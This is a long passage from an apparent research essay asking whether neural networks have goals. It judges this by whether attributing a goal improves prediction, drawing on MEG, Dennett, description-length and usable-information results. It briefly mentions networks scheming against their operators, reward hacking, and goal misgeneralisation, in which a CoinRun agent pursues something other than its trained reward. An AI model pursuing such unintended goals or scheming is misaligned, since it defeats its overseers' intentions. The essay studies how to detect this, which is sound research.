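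The first objection is right, but what it describes isn't a fault on Dennett's criterion, since a goal that can't shorten or improve the prediction adds nothing. The rock seems a weak example against a method that includes rules, because "it stays where it is" predicts the rock as well as "it wants to block the pipe" does, in no more words.

### Comparing goals with chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose a different measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). A forecaster who knows that a mouse wants cheese still has to decide how reliably the mouse will go for it. To allow for imperfect agents that have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it on average and is otherwise as random as possible, as measured by entropy, so that the forecaster assumes nothing beyond the goal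 and the level of success.

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

*P(action) = e<sup>βU(action)</sup> / (sum of e<sup>βU</sup> over all the available actions)*

*U* is the expected utility of an action, and β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β increases, the best action becomes more and more likely. MEG is the improvement over even odds when the forecaster uses the value of β that fits best:

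*MEG = (prediction error with even odds) − (lowest prediction error with any policy in the family)*

If there are several decisions, the errors add up over all of them.

For the mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best value of β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because *e*<sup>β</sup> is then 2, *e*<sup>−β</sup> is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The forecaster's error is 0.50 nats, as before, compared with 0.69 for even odds, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the error approaches zero as β grows without limit, and MEG is 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

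A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident.

Fitting β also stops the score from depending on the units of utility. If the forecaster fixed β at 1, the error for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be 0.13 nats with utilities of +1 and −1, but 0.018 nats with utilities of +2 and −2, although the mouse's behavior is the same. If β can vary, it halves when the utilities double, and the score doesn't change.

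Often the researcher doesn't know what the goal might be. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues choose target variables, search through utility functions that depend on them, and report the highest score.

### The cliff experiments

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30 percent chance of pushing the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

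One experiment measured MEG for policies that usually chose the best move but sometimes made a random one. With random moves 10 percent of the time, MEG was 2.4 nats for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 50 percent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 percent, they were 0.008 and 0.091. The closer the policy came to pure chance, the less any utility function over the squares helped to predict it.

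The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, because the policy was built to pursue the actual reward, yet a made-up utility function predicted it much better. This may be because agents in MEG's maximum entropy family make minor mistakes often and disastrous ones rarely, while these policies slipped just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, β had to be low to allow for the falls, which made the predictions less accurate everywhere else. So a low score for one goal, even the right one, doesn't show that goals are useless for prediction.

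The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal region longer, which made the task easier.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence of a goal, and the score for the actual reward mostly falls. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behavior better than the actual reward does.

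In the top row, the search averaged 34.3, although it should have scored at least 37.8 because it could in principle have found the actual reward. MacDermott and colleagues represented the utility functions with a small neural network, and they note that such a search may not find the best one. It therefore gives only a lower bound on MEG, so MEG may be positive even if a search finds no predictive gain.

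### Every policy optimises something

A search for goals can also fail by finding them everywhere. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a one-line proof that any policy is optimal for some reward function. In each state, the reward function gives 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. The policy therefore always gets the highest possible reward, so no other policy can do better. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, it is the only optimal one. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that even a creature that just twitches is maximising some utility function.

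This reward function has the same problem as the lectern example. Writing it down requires already knowing what the policy does in every state, and someone who has seen the policy in only half the states can fill in only half of it. The policy would still get the highest possible MEG for this reward function, because MEG has no penalty for copying the policy's actions into it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how many stories fit the same behaviour. They separate an agent's reward function from its planner, and then describe three pairs that would produce any given deterministic policy:

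- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward
- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is

Watching the agent for longer can't distinguish between them, since all three predict the same actions. The last pair is a mechanistic description with the word "planner" attached.

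MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the target variables, so that the utility function may depend on what happens in the world but not on the system's own actions. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. None of these can store a copy of a complicated policy. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs.

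The restriction works only if the outcomes are far enough from the actions. Suppose a log file records everything a language model writes. The file's contents are an outcome in the world, but a utility function over them could copy the model's policy just as easily as one over the text itself.

The alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do by giving a utility function of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If the mouse's cheese could be in any of a thousand places, a utility function that lists the right move for each place takes about 1,000 bits, so its starting weight is about 2<sup>−1000</sup>. A device that consists of the same list has about the same starting weight and makes the same predictions, so the goal has no advantage over it. "Get the cheese" is much shorter and could have an advantage. This method doesn't require deciding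 beforehand which outcomes may count, but it does require choosing a language in which to measure length, and a strange enough language could make any goal short.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a penalty on length won't pick out the goal that people would consider reasonable. They expect a realistic account of a human's wishes and biases to be longer than their three artificial pairs of planner and reward, which are hardly longer than the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so the penalty can't be used to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

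This objection is serious for a program that tries to learn what people want by watching them, but less so for a test of the no-goals claim. An artificial goal that is as long as the policy and predicts no better has a predictive gain of zero, which is the right result. The objection does show that a positive gain may leave the researcher unsure which goal produced it.

A search for intentional behaviour can fail to find it if the search is restricted to certain goals. Orseau and colleagues tested a triangle that ran in circles, and the goals they tried did not help predict its movement. Rajcic and Søgaard write that if we probe for intentional behaviour, "we will of course find instances of it", which is true of an unrestricted search.

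### A thermostat with a perfect score

Both remedies limit which goals the researcher may propose, but neither determines the baseline that predictions from those goals must improve on. The two methods use different baselines, and the example of a thermostat shows how much this matters.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 65 degrees, and the room is below that temperature half of the time. The thermostat always turns the heating on when the room is below 65 degrees and off when it is above.

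| What the forecaster uses | Error per decision, in nats |
|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.69 |
| The desire for 65 degrees | 0 |
| The rule "on when below 65" | 0 |
| The rule and the desire together | 0 |

MEG compares the second row with the first, so the thermostat scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always reaches its cheese. Predictive gain compares the fourth row with the third, and is zero. The no-goals claim is about what a goal adds to a mechanistic description, so only predictive gain tests it. A high MEG can't refute the claim, because a simple rule may predict the behaviour just as well.

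When the goal and the rule predict the thermostat's behavior equally well, Orseau's method correctly finds that attributing the goal gives no predictive gain. The method assigns a 50 percent probability that the thermostat is an agent, and the formula for predictive gain then gives −ln(2 × ½), which is zero. The 50 percent is easy to misread as leaving the question open, but the observer can't decide between the two descriptions precisely because the goal adds nothing to the rule's predictions.

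The same gap between the two comparisons appears in a system that only circles a block of four squares. Suppose a forecaster assumes the system has a utility function that favours those squares over all others. Two of the four possible moves from each square stay inside the block, so the forecaster gives the actual move a probability of about one half, compared with one quarter if all four moves were treated as equally likely. MEG is therefore at least about 0.69 nats per move, although a rule with four entries predicts every move exactly.

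Kenton and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish the thermostat's rule from its supposed desire. If an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, a forecaster who attributed that desire to the thermostat would expect it to leave the cooler off in a cold room, but it would turn the cooler on and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent only if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed, so the thermostat isn't one by their definition. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. They say much the same about most networks trained by trial and error, which would change their policy only after retraining.

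*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses another baseline, a policy picked at random from all possible policies. It compares this with picking a reward function at random and then taking a policy that is close to optimal for it. The score is the probability of getting the observed policy in the second way, divided by the probability of getting it in the first.

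Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sorts of policy apart. In small artificial problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores did this less and moved through states that left more options open. In a variant for language models, they fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a text, to mimic frequent rewards, and others from only one randomly chosen token, to mimic rare rewards. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activations, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems.

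This is evidence that a network's training leaves a recognisable trace inside it. But neither classifier was tested on whether attributing a goal predicts the network's behaviour better than the best rule does, so the result isn't yet evidence about goals.

MEG would measure predictive gain if a researcher replaced its baseline of even odds with the best goal-free rule and let the forecaster combine that rule with a goal. Both parts of the subtraction depend on a search, so the researcher might miss a good rule or a good goal. For AlphaGo's policy network, no goal-free rule could predict better than the full list of weights, but a human opponent can't run them.

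## Does the answer depend on how powerful the predictor is?

Someone with a suitable computer can predict the moves of AlphaGo's policy network by running its weights, without supposing that the network wants to win. Dennett had already considered this problem for people, in an objection he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see brokers placing bids as clouds of subatomic particles, and can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without treating anyone as wanting anything. If people have desires only because attributing desires helps to predict them, then people seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

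Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They could do this without noticing that the market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or if someone else had placed the order. Similarly, nobody understands a petrol engine without realising that various devices could be screwed into the spark plug's socket and do the same job.

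### What a goal would do for a Martian

Dennett then imagines a Martian and an Earthling in a predicting contest. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake in time to avoid a crash at an intersection five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

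A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also have calculated what the Earthling would say. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the Earthling, as a piece of machinery so cut off from the traffic, could produce a true sentence about where the car would end up.

The stockbroker example shows that there is a pattern, and the contest shows that the pattern is useful to the Earthling. But the pattern can't make the Martian's predictions more accurate, because they are already perfect. The Martian can even discover the substitutions Dennett describes by repeating the calculation with different finger movements and finding that the market closes at the same figure. Saying "he wants 500 shares" could replace a thousand of these calculations with one sentence, but that helps only a predictor for whom calculation takes significant time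 or effort.

The Martian can predict without attributing goals because it knows where every particle is and has unlimited time. If it had only heard the telephone call, it would have to consider every arrangement of particles that could have produced those sounds and average the results. It could do this in principle, given unlimited time and the right starting probabilities. If it had only an hour, it would do better to attribute goals, as the Earthling does.

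Relative to Nozick's Martians, then, human beings have no goals in this sense. Someone who says that a network has no goals presumably means something that isn't equally true of people, so the claim must be about a weaker predictor. Dennett insisted that how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, but that doesn't settle which predictor it has to work for.

### Running the network

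Anyone with a neural network's weights and a suitable computer is in the Martian's position. Attributing a goal to the network adds nothing to their predictions, whether it plays Go, translates French or schemes against its operators. If we allowed this predictor, the no-goals claim would be true of every network and so couldn't distinguish one from another.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in a risk model that learns about financial crises from the output of a deterministic simulator. The model has a lot of structure to discover when it sees only the simulated prices. If someone gives it the simulator's code, the structure left to discover can shrink sharply, even though the prices are the same.

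Even a predictor who has the weights can calculate the network's output only for a known input, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens. The inputs may also depend on other people. Suppose a network is going to spend a week negotiating with a supplier. To calculate the result, an engineer would have to simulate the supplier as well as the network. Someone who knows that the network is trying to get the lowest price may be able to forecast roughly how the week will end without simulating either. The same engineer can therefore find goals useless for predicting the network's next word but quite useful for predicting the contract.

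### A planner is also a program

A predictor with unlimited computing time gains little from attributing goals to the network, even if it can't see the network's weights. Orseau and colleagues show this with a result from the theory of description length. Their method compares devices, which are rules for turning inputs into outputs, with agents, which have a utility function and a planner. Suppose the devices include every possible program, and a program's prior probability depends only on its length.

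A planner is itself a program. Let its length be *c* bits, and let the utility function take *ℓ* bits. Joined together, they make a program of about *c* + *ℓ* bits that takes in inputs and produces outputs, so it is one of the devices. It makes exactly the same predictions as the agent. If *L*<sub>F</sub> is the length of the shortest description as a device, and *L*<sub>G</sub> is the length of the shortest description as an agent, leaving out the planner, then:

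*L<sub>F</sub> ≤ L<sub>G</sub> + c*

Attributing a goal can therefore save at most *c* bits, no matter how complicated the network is or how long anyone watches it. If the planner takes 500 bits and the network produces a million outputs, attributing a goal saves at most 0.0005 bits per output. Orseau and colleagues call the planner inside the device an "interpreter" for agents.

One objection is that describing a system as a planner with a built-in target attributes a goal to it under another name, so the description shouldn't count as mechanistic. That seems right, but it requires a way to tell which programs are planners, which is easy if the programmer has labelled the parts but much harder if the program is a million lines of arithmetic that happen to compare possible futures.

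### Charging for time

The interpreter result assumes that computing time is free. A *speed prior* is a way of weighting programs that favours fast ones as well as short ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that divides a program's usual weight by its running time:

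*weight = 2<sup>−length</sup> / running time*

*cost in bits = length + log<sub>2</sub>(running time)*

Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Running for a million steps is therefore equivalent to about 20 extra bits, and running for a trillion steps to about 40. Filan and colleagues prove that the total weight of all the data that no program can produce within *t* steps is at most 1/*t*, so slow programs contribute very little.

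This penalty is small for efficient planners and large for crude ones. Suppose a planner finds the best sequence of 100 moves by checking every possible sequence, with four options for each move. It has to check 4<sup>100</sup>, or 2<sup>200</sup>, sequences, so the penalty is at least 200 bits. Listing the 100 moves also takes 200 bits, so the planner saves nothing if the predictor needs only one sequence. It does save bits if the predictor needs sequences for many starting points, because running a thousand searches instead of one adds only about ten bits to the penalty, while listing a thousand sequences takes a thousand times as many bits as listing one.

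Orseau and colleagues write that a speed prior greatly weakens the interpreter result, because a device with a planner inside it is penalized for the time its planning takes. But their agents plan without any such penalty, using the Bellman equation, a formula that calculates the value of an action from the values of the situations it leads to. This creates the opposite problem: if only devices are penalized for computation time, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice, giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> instead of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>.

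This correction is rough because it adds ten bits for a ten-bit goal whether the planning takes a second or a century. Penalizing agents for their planning time would be fairer, but it would bring the interpreter result back. The same planner would get the same penalty in an agent or a device, so the two descriptions would again differ by at most *c* bits. A speed prior therefore makes goals useful only if the predictor can plan with less computation than it takes to run one of the programs on the list. A chess player predicting an opponent can do this because they learned to plan long before the match.

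### A maze with 1,000 cells

Suppose a network steers a mouse through a maze of 1,000 cells, always taking the shortest route to one particular cell. There are four possible moves, so a table of the network's policy takes two bits per cell, or 2,000 bits. Naming the target takes ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If a planner takes 500 bits, the target and the planner together take 510. Suppose everyone has a map, the maze is too winding for the target's direction to help predict the moves, and no other short rule gives them.

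The table below compares five predictors. Each can use its memory to store either entries from the policy table or the goal, and guesses any move it can't work out from what it has stored. Errors are in bits per move, assuming every cell is equally common.

| Predictor | Error without the goal | Error with the goal | Predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the whole policy table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has 10 bits of memory and can't plan | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0 |
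| Has 10 bits of memory and already has a planner | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Has 800 bits of memory and has to store the planner there | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Can run the network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 800 bits, for example, a predictor can store the moves for 400 cells. It has to guess in the other 600, with an error of two bits each, so its average error is 1.2 bits. With the same memory, a predictor can instead store the target and the planner and predict every move correctly.

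A planner also lets a predictor learn much faster. Each observed move provides at most two bits of information, so the predictor needs at least five moves to identify the target. In the best case, it could then predict the moves in the other 995 cells, while a predictor filling in a table would know only the moves for the five cells it had observed.

Penalizing running time makes little difference here. A program can find all the shortest routes by searching outward from the target, which takes about 4,000 steps and so adds 12 bits. Whether a planner with a target counts as a mechanistic description matters much more. If it does, the predictor with 800 bits can store one without attributing a goal to anything, and its predictive gain falls from 1.2 bits to zero. The predictor that already has a planner can do the same by entering a cell's number as the target, so every gain in the table would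 be zero.

In a maze with a million cells, the policy table would take two million bits, the target 20, and the planner still 500. The goal would save almost two million bits compared with the table, but compared with a program that contained the planner it would save 500, the same as in the small maze.

### Predicting the winner but not the move

Increasing the predictor's capacity can make a goal attribution more useful or less useful. In the maze, knowing the target doesn't help a predictor that can't plan. It helps a lot once the predictor can plan, but stops helping once the predictor can run the network.

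Planning can be too difficult even when the goal is simple. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. To do that, it has to consider what the other mouse expects it to do. The work required by the standard method for solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer may therefore know what both mice want and still be unable to predict which way either will go.

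A weak predictor can often foresee a strong game-playing program's result better than its moves. The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers couldn't always predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and would probably beat most people.

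Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that programmers lose the ability to predict their program's moves only "without machine aid". With a second copy of the program, they could predict every move. Someone with a different but equally strong program could predict many of the moves by assuming that the original program aims to win.

*Vingean uncertainty* also describes a player called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The observer also thinks an unexpected move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a mistake if RandomBlue does.

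These beliefs fit together only because the observer can't calculate what the probabilities for single moves imply about a whole game. If those probabilities are accurate, the observer's average error per move is the same for both players. A measure of predictive gain that scores one move at a time therefore couldn't distinguish a player that is trying to win from one that rolls dice. The difference appears only in predictions of how the game will end.

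Dennett noticed something similar in people. Someone using the intentional stance can't predict exactly what a trader will buy and sell, but may be very confident that the trader won't buy utility shares today.

People can easily overestimate how much the goal contributes to such predictions. Suppose a spectator who knows nothing about a Go program or its opponent gives each an even chance of winning. The spectator's average error is 1 bit. A second spectator, who thinks the program is trying to win and is far stronger, gives it a 99 percent chance. If that forecast is accurate, the average error is 0.08 bits. But a spectator who knew only that the program had won 99 of its last 100 games could make the same forecast without attributing a goal to it. The goal attribution would have to improve predictions where the record doesn't help, for example if the program started from a losing position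 it had never faced.

In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, an observer who can predict the result can usually predict the moves too, because nobody can play it so well that an adult can't follow.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Standard information theory doesn't distinguish between these predictors, because it puts no limit on what they can calculate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In theory, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

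Xu and colleagues start from a *predictive family*, written *V*, which is the set of forecasting methods that a predictor is able to use. The *V-entropy* of an outcome *Y* is the lowest average prediction error that any method in the family can achieve. The *usable information* that *X* provides about *Y* is the amount by which *X* lowers this error:

*I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)*

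If *V* contains every possible method, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If it doesn't, computation alone can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message lets an ordinary reader work out much more, though it adds nothing for an unlimited predictor. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore describes the measure as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". Usable information is never negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require that a predictor can always ignore *X*. It can be negative in a single case, as when a goal attribution that usually helps leads the predictor to expect the wrong move.

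Predictive gain needs one more ingredient, because it measures what a goal adds to a description that the predictor already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the theory to include a baseline *B*:

*I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y | B) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B, X)*

If *X* is a goal attribution and *Y* is the network's output, this quantity has the same form as predictive gain, with *V* representing the predictor's limits. Hewitt and colleagues used it to study where language models store grammatical information. They trained one simple classifier to predict a word's part of speech from the word alone, and another to predict it from the word together with the activity in one layer of the network. The difference between the two classifiers' errors shows how much the layer adds to the prediction.

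Hewitt and colleagues found a flaw in the usual method, which compares a classifier given only the layer with one given only the word. If a layer stored the part of speech only for ambiguous words, it would do worse on its own than the word, and the comparison would miss its contribution. In a language model called ELMo, the usual method showed an advantage over the word alone of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When they added each layer to the word instead, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers fell by half. A goal attribution that explains only the cases where a rule fails could likewise look useless when compared with the rule, yet improve predictions when added to it.

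Their formula also shows why knowing a goal can still be useful to someone who has the weights. Imagine 1,000 networks that each steer a mouse to a different cell of the maze. Let *B* be the weights of one network and *X* its target. An unlimited predictor can work out the target from the weights, so *X* adds nothing. Someone who can read the weights but not run them can't work it out. If this person can plan a route, being told *X* may improve their predictions by almost two bits per move.

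The choice of *V* needs more care when there is only one network. The target is then always the same, so a forecasting method could have it built in. If *V* includes that method, the lowest error without *X* is zero, and *X* provides no gain. This is the interpreter problem again, and a time limit alone doesn't solve it.

Xu and colleagues prove that adding methods to *V* never increases the prediction error, with or without *X*. They don't prove that the difference between the two errors always changes in the same direction, and in the maze it rises and then falls.

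### When a shortcut stops being useful

An experiment on simpler patterns shows a similar rise and fall. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. They take the program with the smallest sum of program length and prediction error among those the observer has time to run. They call this program's length the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure the observer can find. The program's prediction error measures how random the data looks to that observer.

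The output of a random number generator shows why the time limit matters. Dennett's frame F has a short description if someone can work out which generator produced its noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer with a realistic amount of time finds almost no structure in the output of a cryptographically secure generator, even though that output has a short description. The proof makes the usual assumption that such generators exist.

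Their experiment used a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained neural networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 64 steps. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others also had to produce intermediate rows, as often as every four steps.

Below a certain amount of computing power, the networks that predicted the final row directly did better, and they learned more structure as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks were learning about gliders and what happens when gliders collide. Above that amount, the networks that worked in four-step intervals suddenly did better, and the measured structure fell sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule for a single step and were applying it repeatedly, so they no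 longer needed information about gliders.

Gliders are only an analogy for goals, but attributing a goal is also a shortcut for predictors that can't do the full calculation, and it too can become unnecessary for predictors that can. Finzi and colleagues expect shortcuts to become unnecessary only rarely with natural data, because nobody could predict a page of text by simulating the physics of its author. Neural networks are an exception, since anyone with the weights can run them.

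Chess shows that the shortest description may be the hardest to use. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle find perfect moves by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the calculation. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead relies on a network with tens of millions of parameters. Someone with unlimited time could use the short program to find the best move, but would mispredict AlphaZero whenever it played a worse one. On an ordinary computer, running AlphaZero is the better way to predict its moves.

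### The limits that have to be stated

Anyone who claims that a network has no goals should say what the predictor knows about the network, particularly whether it has the weights or only a record of past behaviour. They should also say how long a description the predictor can store and how much time it has for each forecast. The time needed to find a good description matters too. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information for ignoring this time, because a predictor may be able to use a method that it could never have discovered.

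A predictor can use a goal to predict a network's behavior only if it can plan. Anyone claiming that a network has no goals in this sense should therefore state separately what planner the predictor has, and whether a program that combines a planner with a target counts as a mechanistic description. If every such program counts, the claim has almost no content for any predictor with enough memory and time to run one.

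A claim that met these conditions might concern an engineer who has a million past outputs but not the weights, can store ten million bits, and has an hour on a particular computer to make each forecast with the best planning software available. The claim wouldn't automatically extend to engineers with other computers. One with a faster computer might be able to work out what a goal implies when the first engineer couldn't, and one with a slower computer might need a goal as a shortcut where the first engineer could calculate the answer directly. Researchers would have to test several levels of capacity, including intermediate ones, because in the maze the weakest and strongest predictors both gain nothing from knowing the target.

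## Does the answer depend on the inputs and the variables chosen?

An engineer with a million past outputs can score forecasts only on the inputs that led to those outputs. Prediction error is an average, so an input that came up a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that came up once. If *P(x)* is how often input *x* occurs, then:

*predictive gain = sum over x of P(x) × (gain on input x)*

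This is a sensible way to score forecasts for someone who makes many of them and wants to do well overall. A chess player benefits more from knowing how an opponent handles ordinary openings than from knowing what the opponent would do in a position that arises once in a lifetime. But it also makes the gain depend on both the network and the set of inputs.

A network that takes many actions in a row also partly determines its own inputs, because each action affects the next input. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of MEG, their measure of how much better than even odds a utility function predicts a policy. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different places.

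Suppose a mouse starts at a fork. The left branch leads through 100 junctions with two exits each, and the mouse gets no cheese if it takes one wrong turn. The right branch leads to an empty room, where the mouse makes 100 left-or-right moves that affect nothing. Two mice would each take every correct turn on the left branch and wander at random in the room, but at the fork the first turns left and the second turns right. Supposing that the first mouse wants cheese lets us predict all 101 of its choices, so that mouse scores 101 × 0.69, or about 70 nats. The second mouse scores 0.69 nats, all from the fork, because MEG counts reliably avoiding the cheese as well as reliably seeking it. Its score is this low even though it would reach the cheese every time if it were placed on the left branch.

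### A signal in one trial out of a thousand

A goal can be hard to detect if it only affects behavior on rare inputs, even when the network has no influence over which inputs it receives. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right of a small grid. The mouse moves at random unless a light is on, in which case it always goes to the cheese. The light is on in 1 trial out of 1,000.

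Consider a forecaster who thinks that the mouse wants cheese and pursues it equally well in every trial. The mouse moves toward the cheese with an overall probability of:

*0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005*

The best this forecaster can do is to give the move toward the cheese a probability of 50.05 percent every time. The error is then:

*−0.5005 × ln 0.5005 − 0.4995 × ln 0.4995 = 0.6931467 nats*

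Even odds give an error of 0.6931472 nats, so attributing the goal gains only 0.0000005.

A second forecaster thinks the mouse wants cheese only when the light is on. It gives even odds in the 999 out of 1,000 trials with the light off and predicts perfectly in the other, so its average error is 0.999 × 0.6931472, or 0.6924541 nats. Its gain is about 0.0007 nats, some 1,400 times the first forecaster's. When the light is on, the second forecaster gains the full 0.69 nats.

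MEG can give either of the first two figures, depending on the target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the score is 0.0000005. MacDermott and colleagues also allow target variables that the mouse can't affect, and recommend including an agent's instructions among them. If the light is a target variable too, a utility function can assign getting the cheese a higher utility than not getting it when the light is on, and the same utility when the light is off. The score then rises to 0.0007.

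All these gains are relative to even odds. A goal-free rule that gives the mouse's direction for each position of the cheese when the light is on would predict just as well, so the gains don't show that this mouse has a goal. They illustrate how averaging over a thousand trials can make a gain look small.

### Average, conditional and worst-case claims

Nobody can measure a gain of exactly zero, so a testable claim has to allow some tolerance. Suppose researchers ignore gains below 0.001 nats. Whether the mouse passes then depends on which trials the claim covers.

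| Version of the no-goals claim | Highest gain over even odds, in nats | Below 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all trials | 0.0007 | Yes |
| Conditional on the light being off | 0 | Yes |
| Conditional on the light being on | 0.69 | No |
| Worst case over both kinds of trial | 0.69 | No |

A low average does limit how high the gain can be on rare inputs, but not by much. If a kind of input occurs with probability *p*, and the predictor can recognise it, the predictor can use a goal attribution there and ignore it everywhere else. The average gain is therefore at least *p* times the gain on that kind of input, which means that:

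*gain on that kind of input ≤ average gain / p*

If the average gain is 0.001 nats, the gain on an input that occurs once in 1,000 trials can be at most 1 nat. This limit rules nothing out for a choice between two actions, where the gain over even odds can't average more than 0.69 nats anyway. To be sure that the gain on such inputs was below 0.01 nats, researchers would have to show that the average gain was below 0.00001 nats.

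If the average gain is exactly zero, it must also be zero for every recognisable kind of input that ever occurs, so the average and worst-case claims are equivalent. They differ if we allow a tolerance or consider inputs that haven't occurred.

A worst-case claim also has to be about kinds of input rather than single inputs, because anyone who has seen what a network did on one input can name a goal that would have predicted it, as Dennett did for his lectern.

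### Goals that show only on new inputs

An input that never occurs has no weight in the average, however the network would respond to it. Langosco and colleagues studied this problem under the name *goal misgeneralisation*, where a network keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In their best-known example, an agent they trained on the video game CoinRun ran past its coin.

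It is hard to tell from the results of such a game what the agent is after. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59 percent of the levels where it had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, so the trained agent's score is little evidence of an interest in coins. The researchers thought that its small advantage might come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

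Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent, instead of going for the coin, was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those values would have wrongly predicted, in every one of those trials, that it would stop there.

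This result weakens the case for a goal. "Move right" names a direction and hardly describes an outcome. A goal-free rule such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" might predict the agent just as well, and Langosco and colleagues did not compare the two on this agent.

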